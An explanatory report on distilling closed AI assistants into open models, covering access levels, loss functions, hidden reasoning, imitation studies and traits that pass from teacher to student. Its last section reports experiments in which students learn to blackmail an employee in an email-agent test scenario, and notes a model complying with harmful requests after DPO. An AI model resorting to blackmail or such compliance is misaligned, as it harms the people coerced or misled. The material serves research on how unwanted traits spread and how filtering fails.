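# Distilling closed AI assistants into open models: what transfers, what can be traced, and whether interpretability findings carry over

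## Closed assistants, open models and what can be seen inside each

Distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, presents distillation mainly as a way to save money, because a small student can do most of what a large teacher does on some task and run on cheaper hardware. Developers of open language models also use it to get training data. An assistant needs a great many good example answers, which people are slow and expensive at writing, and assistants such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini produce them on request.

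The companies that make closed assistants sell the answers but keep the weights private. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds to any input. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download, as Alibaba does with many of its Qwen models and Meta did with Llama. A fully open model, which is much rarer, also comes with its training data and training code. Many open models have learned from closed assistants, so some of their behaviour began in a system that only the company that made it can look inside.

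### From base model to assistant

Every assistant starts as a base model. Developers cut a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust a network's weights until it predicts each next token as well as it can. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that this simple task demands a lot of the network. To continue a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?", a model needs some method of multiplication, and to continue a story, it needs some account of what the characters want.

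A base model has no settled voice of its own and will continue a text in almost any voice. A developer can already get a crude assistant from it by formatting the input as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model write the Assistant's part. Marks and colleagues mention an early version that opened with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully.

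Post-training, which covers all training after the base model, builds that character into the weights. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model, still by predicting the next token, to reproduce those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on human ratings, or from an automatic check where the task allows one, as in mathematics. Between SFT and reinforcement learning, many developers add a preference stage, often direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, describe the result as a model that has become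 good at playing one character, the helpful and harmless "AI Assistant".

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published this whole process for its Olmo 3 models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, ran two much shorter stages on selected text, and then applied SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-weight reasoning model took roughly 56 days, about 47 for the base model and nine for post-training. A developer can therefore change how an assistant behaves in a small fraction of the time it takes to build one.

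The SFT answers in Olmo 3 came from other models. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the smaller reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two open-weight teachers, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The conversational version, Olmo 3 Instruct, started from that reasoning model and trained on about 2.2 million further examples, some of them from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A fully open model can therefore have closed teachers, and Ai2 can publish the text GPT-4.1 wrote but not how the model produced it.

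Ai2 also released RL-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT on the teachers' answers. It is a useful comparison, but a less clean one than its name suggests, because Ettinger and colleagues had mixed instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of base training to prepare the model for post-training.

### A teacher, a student and twenty thousand rollouts

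A rollout is one complete answer sampled from a model, along with the model's reasoning where that is visible. The simplest form of distillation is to collect a rollout from the teacher for each prompt in a set, then use SFT to train the student to copy those rollouts.

One person can now distill one model into another. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) sampled 20,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 SFT set, collected rollouts from Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, and fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model on them. The rollouts cost about $3 and the training about $30. The teacher and student came from different companies and started from different weights, and the student received only text from the teacher.

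Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* follows the same pattern with a closed student. The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on rollouts for 10,000 Olmo prompts, each time from a different teacher, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Because the prompts were fixed, any difference between the resulting students must come from the teachers' text or from chance variation between runs.

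Distillation that uses only the teacher's text is called black-box distillation. With more access, a developer can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each token or its internal states. Sometimes a developer gets less than the full text. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a documentation page for people who call Claude through OpenAI's software, states that this route does not return Claude's thinking and refers readers to the native interface for summaries. A student of such a teacher learns from the answers and perhaps from a summary of the reasoning.

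### What each kind of access allows

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) sorted access to AI systems by what an outside auditor can do with it. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and internal states and fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access, a separate category, covers information about how the developer built the system, including its training data. The table below adapts their scheme to distillation. "Yes" means technically possible, even if the provider's terms of use forbid it.

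| What the developer gives out | Distil from it? | Trace its training data? | Inspect its activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text through an API | Yes, from the text alone | Not directly | No |
| Text and output probabilities | Yes, with more information per token | Not directly | No |
| Published weights | Yes, from text, probabilities or internal states | Not directly | Yes |
| Published weights with training data | Yes, in all the same ways | Yes | Yes, and stage by stage if the developer also releases checkpoints |

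Output probabilities are becoming hard to get from the leading closed models. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. An API can return only the chosen token or also include the probabilities, usually as logarithms ("logprobs"). Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores requests for them. OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, says that support for parameters varies between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. Forum users give more detail. One, in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Another, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, gets probabilities from those two models with reasoning switched off. A third reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, while the older 2.5 Flash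 does. Forum posts are weak evidence, and providers can change these settings at any time. But the reports are consistent, and anyone distilling from a current closed reasoning model should probably plan on getting only text.

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders inspect its internal states but reveals very little about how it was trained. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, points out that even white-box access typically excludes the training data. Some developers withhold more than the training data. Alibaba released the finished Qwen 3 32B without its base model, as Ettinger and colleagues note, so outsiders cannot compare the model before and after post-training.

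Ai2 (2026) described how Goodfire, an interpretability company, used Ai2's published post-training materials to trace an unwanted behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* documents the behaviour in the older OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complies with harmful requests that carry a formatting instruction, such as a request for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor. The checkpoint from just before DPO refuses the same prompts, and both checkpoints refuse when the word limit is removed. Comparing the two checkpoints places the fault in the DPO stage, but finding the training examples behind it requires the preference data, which Ai2 had also released. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes a model's internals, included the OLMo models and the Swiss model Apertus because their training data are known and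 their developers released a checkpoint after each stage.

Copying a model requires the least access of anything in the table, and examining its internals requires much more. Developers can train any number of student models on a closed assistant's outputs without seeing how the assistant works internally. If they publish a student's weights, anyone can examine that student's internals.

### Tools for looking inside

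As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, are the intermediate results of the computation, and all the tools below read or change them.

An activation direction is a vector, a list of numbers of the same length, that corresponds to some concept or tendency. Lu and colleagues built one for "being the Assistant" in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five differently worded instructions, which gave 1,200 rollouts per role. They averaged the activations over the rollouts in which the model really took on the role, and did the same for rollouts in which it answered as itself. The direction is the difference of the averages:

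*a* = (mean activation as the Assistant) − (mean activation over the roles)

A high score along *a* means that the model's current state resembles its usual Assistant state, but this correlation doesn't show that the direction affects behaviour. Researchers test for an effect by steering. They add a multiple of *a* to the activations *h* while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + *ka*, and watch what changes. When Lu and colleagues told an unsteered model to act as a lawyer, it would typically offer legal advice while still calling itself a language model. Steering models slightly away from the Assistant (a negative *k*) made them more inclined to take on such a role completely. When steered further, they often drifted into a mystical, theatrical way of speaking.

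Unlike this way of finding a direction, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to know in advance what to look for. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Researchers then name each feature by reading the passages that activate it. Marks and colleagues cite features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are active on text where people show those traits and that make the Assistant behave the same way when injected. They also report that an autoencoder trained on a base model typically works well on the assistant made from it, which suggests that post-training mostly reuses concepts the base model already had. But this evidence covers only a base model and its assistant, not two models that began from different weights.

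Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin, and the same sentence about Oakland with Sacramento. A researcher can save one layer's activations from the Oakland run and write them into the Dallas run. If the answer switches to Sacramento, those activations carried the information that decided it. Google DeepMind's team notes that the literature recommends swapping activations over setting them to zero. One good reason is that zeroing a layer may put the model in a state that doesn't occur in ordinary use.

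A circuit is a small set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced one for the Dallas prompt inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million features, and mapped how those features influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these, together with features for "capital", promoted the answer Austin. To test the map, they suppressed the Texas features in the real model and switched on the California features found with the Oakland prompt, and the model answered Sacramento. They also found a shortcut that contributed to the answer Austin alongside this two-step route.

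Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the method has serious limits. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the map describes the substitute model, so every claim about Haiku needs a separate test. Haiku is also closed, so they could do the work because they were at Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can rerun it on the same weights.

### Behaviour, descent and computation

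Three questions about a student model and its teacher are easy to confuse: whether the student behaves like the teacher, whether anyone can show that it was distilled from that teacher, and whether it arrives at its answers in the same way.

Researchers need only text from two models to compare their behaviour on the same prompts. But a resemblance doesn't establish that one model descends from the other, because both may have been trained on the same web pages or have learned from some third model. A model can also inherit a behaviour without showing obvious signs of its source. Gemma 3 27B tends to write despairing answers when users keep telling it that it is wrong, and Conmy's Qwen student picked up a milder form of this. Conmy then removed every rollout containing words such as "Google" or "Gemma" and trained again. The new student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it was just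 as despairing as before. Showing descent requires some kind of record, or a test that detects traces which other explanations can't account for.

SFT on text trains the student to match the teacher's words but doesn't directly constrain how it computes them. A student that learns to write "Austin" after the Dallas prompt might use Texas as an intermediate step, or it might have memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, and its output on that prompt would be the same either way. Finding out which route each model uses requires intervening on activations in both the teacher and the student. Only the company that holds the weights can do that with a closed teacher, so anyone else needs an open teacher to make the comparison.

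## How a closed assistant's answers train an open model

To distil a closed assistant, a developer chooses prompts, collects the teacher's answers, throws out the bad ones, fine-tunes a student on the rest and tests the result. The procedure works the same way with an open-weight teacher, so researchers can study it without a closed one.

### Prompts, answers and filters

The choice of prompts limits what a student can learn, because it trains only on the teacher's answers to those prompts. A developer can reuse an existing prompt set, as in the experiment above that distilled Gemma 3 27B into a Qwen base model, or have a language model write more questions like a few seed examples. A developer can also collect conversations that users have posted online. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this for the main training set in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*,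 without calling OpenAI's API. They combined about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations from the website ShareGPT with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a published dataset and 10,000 examples from public Discord servers.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that SFT sets have since grown to around a million prompts. He adds that prompts are now often the hardest thing to get, particularly those that come with an environment in which the model can later train with reinforcement learning.

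A developer can sample several answers to each prompt and use a filter to pick the best. *SimCT* (2026), a study of distillation between model families, sampled eight teacher answers to each maths or coding prompt and kept one, using a correctness check where available and a quality filter otherwise. This produced 10,000 examples per teacher. Filtering like this catches wrong answers, but it can miss unwanted traits in answers that look fine.

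Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned the student to predict only ChatGPT's side of each conversation, making one pass through the data. They evaluated it on new prompts, after dropping any that overlapped too much with a training example.

Generating the rollouts in the Gemma-to-Qwen experiment cost about $3. This covered about 3 million prompt tokens and 18 million answer tokens, or 900 for each of the 20,000 answers. At listed prices of $0.08 per million input tokens and $0.16 per million output tokens, the prompts cost $0.24 and the answers cost $2.88. Training cost $30 on a rented service and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Filtering costs extra, and using a stronger model to read every rollout adds noticeably to such a small total.

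Gemma is an open-weight stand-in for a closed model, and closed models cost more to use. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* puts the average cost per test task at $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model and $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable, a ratio of about 70. If a closed teacher cost 70 times as much as Gemma, the answers would cost about $220 and the training would still cost $30. One person could afford that, but probably not a million long answers.

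### What one sampled word leaves out

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. The classic loss for distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, and it uses all of the teacher's output probabilities. Write *p*(*v*) for the probability that the teacher gives to token *v* at some point in a text, and *q*(*v*) for the student's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are, summing over every token in the vocabulary:

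KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Hinton and colleagues used the cross-entropy, −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*), which differs from the KL divergence by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, so training on either changes the student in the same way.

A developer who has only the teacher's text knows which token *y* the teacher wrote but not how likely the alternatives were. The loss at each token is therefore the ordinary next-token loss, −log *q*(*y*), and the loss for a rollout is the average over its tokens.

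Suppose a text begins "The film was", and only four continuations are possible. The probabilities below are made up. The last two columns show how one small training step pushes the student's raw score for each word up or down under each loss. With full probabilities, the push is *p* − *q*. With text alone, training treats the sampled word as if the teacher had given it probability 1.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push with full probabilities | Push after seeing only "good" |
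|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| great | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| fine | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| terrible | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.39 | −0.40 |

The teacher gives "great" three times the probability that the student does, but training the student only on "good" makes it less likely to produce "great". The training also lowers the probabilities of "fine" and "great" equally, though the teacher rates one clearly more likely than the other.

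These errors cancel out over many samples. The teacher writes "great" 30% of the time, and each time the student gets a push of +0.90 towards it. In the other 70% of cases the push is −0.10, so the average is 0.3 × 0.90 − 0.7 × 0.10 = +0.20, the same as with the full probabilities. Training on sampled text therefore leads to the same distribution in the long run, but with more noise. Long rollouts rarely repeat a context, though, so the student usually gets one sample per context and has to generalize from similar ones. If the samples are filtered, or drawn in a way that favours the teacher's most likely words, the student learns the distribution of the resulting text instead of the teacher's original distribution.

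Hinton and colleagues made the unlikely options more visible by dividing the raw scores by a "temperature" *T* before turning them into probabilities. At *T* = 2 the teacher's column above becomes roughly 0.45, 0.32, 0.17 and 0.06. They also added a loss term for the correct answer, and multiplied the teacher's term by *T*² because softening shrinks its effect on the weights by that factor. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) explains that the relative sizes of even very small probabilities carry much of what the teacher has learned. For example, they can show that "terrible" is a more likely description of a film than "Tuesday", which a single sampled "good" doesn't reveal.

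The value of the probabilities depends on how much other data the student has. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) found that distillation helps most when training data are scarce, and less as the data grow. A developer who can buy plenty of text from a closed teacher probably doesn't lose much by not having the probabilities.

Most people who use the word "distillation" today mean training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), distinguishes this looser sense from the 2015 method. The stronger model, or teacher, may write answers, compare pairs of answers for a preference stage, or check answers during reinforcement learning.

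### Hidden and summarized reasoning

Providers of closed models usually hide or summarize the intermediate steps the models write before answering. This probably hurts a distiller more than the missing probabilities do, because collecting more answers won't reveal the hidden steps.

A full trace for 347 × 28 might compute 347 × 30 = 10,410, then 347 × 2 = 694, then subtract to get 9,716. Each step is short, and a modest student model can learn to write it from the steps before. If the training text jumps from the question to 9,716, the student has to learn to do the whole calculation internally before it writes the first digit. If it can't, training rewards it for guessing, a risk that Gudibande and colleagues also raise for facts the student hasn't learned. A summary such as "I multiplied by 30 and corrected for the difference" gives the method, but the student still has to calculate the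 answer.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls reasoning traces especially valuable training data because they can contain information that the final answer omits. It describes an internal study that isolates the traces' contribution to cyber skills. Every student starts from the same pretrained model. Baseline students train on what users normally see (final responses, reasoning summaries and the teacher's tool use), and the study compares them with students that get the exact traces.

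Lambert thinks such data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning tokens. A developer can instead take the reasoning from an open-weight teacher, as Ai2 did with QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. The developer can also have the student generate its own reasoning by sampling many attempts at each problem, fine-tuning it on those that reach the right answer, and repeating the process. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes this method as workable but somewhat wasteful of computing power.

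### When the student writes and the teacher grades

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student to continue text written by the teacher, but once in use, the student continues its own text. If it makes a mistake in the second line of a proof, it has to continue from that mistake, which the teacher's proofs rarely showed it how to do, and one error can lead to more. On-policy distillation trains the student on text it writes itself. The student writes an answer, the teacher gives its next-token probabilities at each point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

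The usual loss reverses the divergence to KL(*q* ‖ *p*), which weights each word's term by how often the student would write it. In the film example, "terrible" contributes almost nothing to the original divergence because the teacher hardly ever writes it. In the reversed divergence, its term is 0.40 × log(0.40/0.01), or about 1.5, by far the largest. The reversed loss therefore mainly penalizes the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't.

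The teacher's and student's probabilities are harder to compare when the two models split text into tokens differently. In an example from *SimCT*, the teacher splits "happy" into "hap" and "py", while the student splits it into "ha", "pp" and "y". The teacher's probability for "hap" then has no counterpart in the student's output at that point. Distillation from text alone avoids this problem because the student's tokenizer splits the teacher's text in its own way.

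One crude solution is to compare only the tokens that both vocabularies share. *SimCT* adds the shortest stretches of text whose boundaries both tokenizers respect, such as the whole of "happy". Each model scores the stretch by averaging the log probabilities of its own tokens:

score = (1/*k*) × Σ log *p*(token *j* given the text before it)

where *k* is the number of tokens that model needs. The average keeps a model from penalizing a word just because its tokenizer cuts it into more pieces.

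The researchers tested this on three teacher–student pairs and averaged the scores from four maths and coding benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B teaching Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini, SFT on the teacher's text scored 51.3, on-policy distillation over shared tokens 52.0, and *SimCT* 55.1. Phi started at 50.9 and the teacher scored 59.3, so *SimCT* closed about half the gap. With the same teacher, the much smaller Gemma-2-2B only went from 30.9 to 32.8. Across the three pairs, *SimCT* improved on SFT by an average of 6%. Part of that may come from extra training, because every on-policy student started from the SFT student. The comparison with distillation over shared tokens is fairer, and *SimCT* scored higher for all three pairs.

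On-policy distillation doesn't work with a closed teacher that returns only text, because it needs the teacher's probabilities for each token the student writes. Such a teacher can still grade the student's answers in words, for example by scoring them against a list of criteria. This gives one judgement per answer, whereas on-policy distillation gives a full set of probabilities per token. Lambert calls such graders messy, doubts that they add much, and thinks the strongest closed models are too expensive to use this way.

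Some developers use on-policy distillation with only their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes developers who train several specialist models by reinforcement learning and distil them into one, or who use an earlier version of a model to restore skills that later training erased. Z.ai distils across training stages in this way for its open-weight GLM-5, according to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. So when an open model's documentation mentions distillation, the teacher may be one of the developer's own models.

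### What imitating ChatGPT taught in 2023

In 2023, several open models trained on ChatGPT's answers appeared nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To test whether such training worked that well, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's text.

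The results looked excellent at first. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers judged around 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, but the student still improved on LLaMA without this training, which often failed to follow instructions at all.

However, training on the broad mix of conversations didn't improve scores on tests with checkable answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 20 before this training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. More imitation data didn't help, and the students' scores on coding, maths and general knowledge stayed level or fell. Using a larger base model improved scores on every test.

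The students learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA before this training also used a list 13% of the time, while the student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. That nearly equals the 83% rate for a second sample from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the student gave an overview, a numbered list and a closing summary, like ChatGPT, but nearly everything in its answer was false. The students also became less toxic because they had learned to decline in ChatGPT's style.

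Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 6,000 examples resembling Natural Questions, and a 13-billion-parameter student trained on them scored 27 on that benchmark, closing 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA and ChatGPT. Their explanation is that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge, and a small amount of fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to draw on it. They argued that imitating ChatGPT across the board would take a far larger and more varied dataset, perhaps approaching the scale of pretraining. They also acknowledged that they had tried only SFT and fairly simple data collection.

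### Reasoning traces

DeepSeek-R1 gave developers a teacher that showed all its work. DeepSeek used it to train several smaller models, including a series based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training set at 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, more than 25 times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives these scores on a hard mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of competition problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

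| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

These student models gained ability as well as style. The smallest solves 84% of the MATH problems, which it could not do by imitating style alone. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from a stronger model.

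The result can't be credited to the traces alone, because the amount of data and the quality of the base models had also changed. It is also more consistent with the older study than it first appears. Training on worked mathematics solutions means imitating a narrow skill with a lot of data, which had already worked in 2023. Small students also still copy the teacher incompletely. Going from the 32-billion-parameter student to the 1.5-billion one lowers the score by 10 points on MATH, but by 28 on GPQA, which requires scientific knowledge, and by 44 on AIME, which requires longer and harder arguments.

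Copies of reasoning models soon became cheap to make. CNBC's *How DeepSeek used distillation to train its artificial intelligence model* reported in early 2025 that researchers at Berkeley claimed to have recreated OpenAI's reasoning model in 19 hours for $450, and that a group from Stanford and the University of Washington had made one in 26 minutes for under $50. These sums can only cover fine-tuning a base model somebody else had paid to pretrain.

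### How much distillation adds now

Lambert argued in 2026 that distillation is "becoming less impactful". It matters mainly in SFT and late in base training, where it helps a student start to reason. The best open models then go through extensive reinforcement learning, which accounts for much more of their final performance than it used to. At that stage, a closed teacher's text can't replace the model's own attempts. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a new field, citing a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The developers of Olmo 3 and of OpenThoughts, another open reasoning dataset, struggled to improve their recipes by switching to stronger teachers.

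The Zyphra developer agrees, noting that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from its base model by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. This was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly, but it worked. In the same post, the developer doubts that anyone can now repeat the experiment cleanly, because reasoning traces are widespread online and end up in the data used to train base models.

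Other assessments give distillation more weight. In February, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated that the Claude exchanges Anthropic attributes to two Chinese companies came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's SFT set. He thought that much text could meaningfully improve a model, though he still didn't consider it crucial. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not enough to make up for the roughly tenfold disadvantage of many Chinese and open-model developers. It calls its evidence patchy. Part of that evidence is that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons.

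Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, cited in the Hindustan Times, gives the highest estimate. Researchers put Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones, and Khan thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026, so by Khan's estimate distillation could be saving their developers almost four months.

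Khan and Lambert may disagree less than they seem to. Distilled data could contribute a small share of a model's final score and still save months, if reinforcement learning takes much longer from a poor start. A strong open model doesn't settle how much distillation contributes, either. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that distilled models only appear to match the originals, on select benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this is no longer consistently true, and cited the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1. But its predecessor, GLM-5, went through three stages of reinforcement learning after SFT, so if GLM 5.1 was trained similarly, its skills are weak evidence of what distillation contributed.

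A proper test of distillation would train the same model twice, with and without a closed teacher's text, and put both versions through the same reinforcement learning. The closest thing so far is ByteDance's decision not to use distillation to improve its models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff about the decision in July and acknowledged that it was causing the company to fall behind. But ByteDance differs from its rivals in many other ways, and the Hindustan Times report of his remarks relies partly on a Chinese technology blog's paraphrase.

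## Traits that pass to the student even after filtering

A developer who distils a teacher for its skill at maths or coding also trains the student on everything else in the teacher's answers. The student may pick up the teacher's tone, its confusion about today's date, or its tendency to let people come to harm in pursuit of a goal. In several experiments from 2026, removing answers that showed an unwanted trait from the training data barely reduced that trait in the student.

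Developers use a teacher's answers mostly in SFT, and for some assistants SFT also determines much of their behavior. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that were given only SFT after pretraining with the production models, which go through further stages such as reinforcement learning. The SFT-only models scored much like the production ones on refusals, ethical dilemmas, cheating in programming tasks and 50,000 anonymized user prompts. The company's interpretability team, which ran the comparison, doesn't claim that this holds for other companies' models, but the result made SFT data the natural place to look for the causes of Gemini's unwanted traits.

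### Swapping answers instead of deleting them

The same Google DeepMind team then studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT:

- Negative emotion: how distressed the model sounds, from 0 to 10, when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.
- Date confusion: how often it doubts that the year is really 2026, over 800 requests to summarize documents dated 2026.
- Blackmail: how often it resorts to blackmail in a variant of a test scenario from Anthropic. The model handles a company's email, learns of an affair, and can use it as leverage.

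Olmo 3 shows none of these traits to speak of. It differs from Gemini in its base model, its SFT prompts and its SFT answers, so comparing the two finished assistants doesn't reveal which difference matters. The team therefore kept the Gemini 3 Flash base model and changed the rest in steps:

1. Train it on 10,000 of Olmo's prompts with Olmo's original answers. If a trait survives, it probably comes from pretraining.
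2. Keep the same prompts but replace every answer with one from Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the trait returns, the answers caused it.
3. Use Gemini's answers for some prompts and Olmo's for the others, retrain, and measure again. Repeating this with different subsets narrows down which answers matter.

Blackmail and date confusion appeared when the student learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when it learned from Olmo's. With Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 as the teacher, the student's scores also moved toward the teacher's. The match was loose, since students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail.

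Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's SFT prompts with Olmo's, and after that the choice of teacher made little difference.

To find out which answers carried the other two traits, the team had a model flag every prompt where either Gemini's or Olmo's answer had some feature. It flagged 734 prompts for mentioning a date and 540 for roleplay. The results had the same pattern for date confusion with the date prompts and for blackmail with the roleplay prompts:

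| Answers on the flagged prompts | Answers on all other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Olmo | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Absent |
| None, prompts deleted | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Present, almost as strongly as with no deletion |

The last two rows differ only in the training data for 5% to 7% of the prompts. When the team deletes the roleplay prompts, the student has no roleplay examples and has to generalize from the other 9,460 answers, all by Gemini. Swapping the answers instead gives it 540 examples of how Olmo handles roleplay. A swap is therefore a stronger intervention than a filter, and its success doesn't mean that a better filter would have worked.

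The team attributes the link with roleplay to Gemini's tendency to play along with fictional set-ups, such as the blackmail scenario. A student that picks up this tendency plays along with the scenario too. The team thinks date confusion comes most strongly from the date prompts, but fits well enough with Gemini's other answers that the student still learns it when those prompts are filtered out.

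Blackmail was also much easier to bring about than date confusion. The team tried three more subsets: 210 prompts where either model refused, the 89 of these that came from one safety dataset, and 2,327 prompts where either model mentioned that it might be in a simulation. None affected date confusion more than a random swap of the same size, but almost all affected blackmail. Using Gemini's answers on just the 89 safety dataset prompts, and Olmo's on the rest, raised the blackmail rate, so the roleplay explanation looks incomplete. The team calls its results preliminary, and the blackmail scores were noisy even when it mixed the two sets of answers at random.

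### The same test across companies

In the main DeepMind runs, the teacher and student were both Gemini models. Conmy's replication paired teachers and students from different companies, using 20,000 Olmo prompts for each pair.

For blackmail, the teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails almost every time in a version of the scenario where its assigned goal, serving American interests, conflicts with the company's plans. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that was already a finished assistant. Its blackmail rate rose from 4.7% (7 of 150 runs) before training to 26% (116 of 450) after, with individual rates of 21% to 31% across three training runs.

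Conmy then flagged 844 roleplay prompts, about 4% of the total. Deleting them left the blackmail rate at 26%. Replacing Gemma's answers to them with answers from a Qwen assistant that blackmails only 2% of the time lowered the rate to 8.7%, undoing about four-fifths of the increase. This agrees closely with DeepMind's result, and none of the models was a Gemini model.

Two other students didn't learn to blackmail from Gemma. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model blackmailed in at most 1% of runs, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in at most 3%. Conmy thinks the Llama model was too small, since nearly half its answers to the scenario broke down into gibberish. The Qwen result is harder to explain. The trouble a base model might have with the email tools doesn't clearly account for it, since the Nemotron student was also erratic with them and both students engaged with the scenario. So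 a student that seems able to show a trait can fail to pick it up, even when the teacher shows it almost every time.

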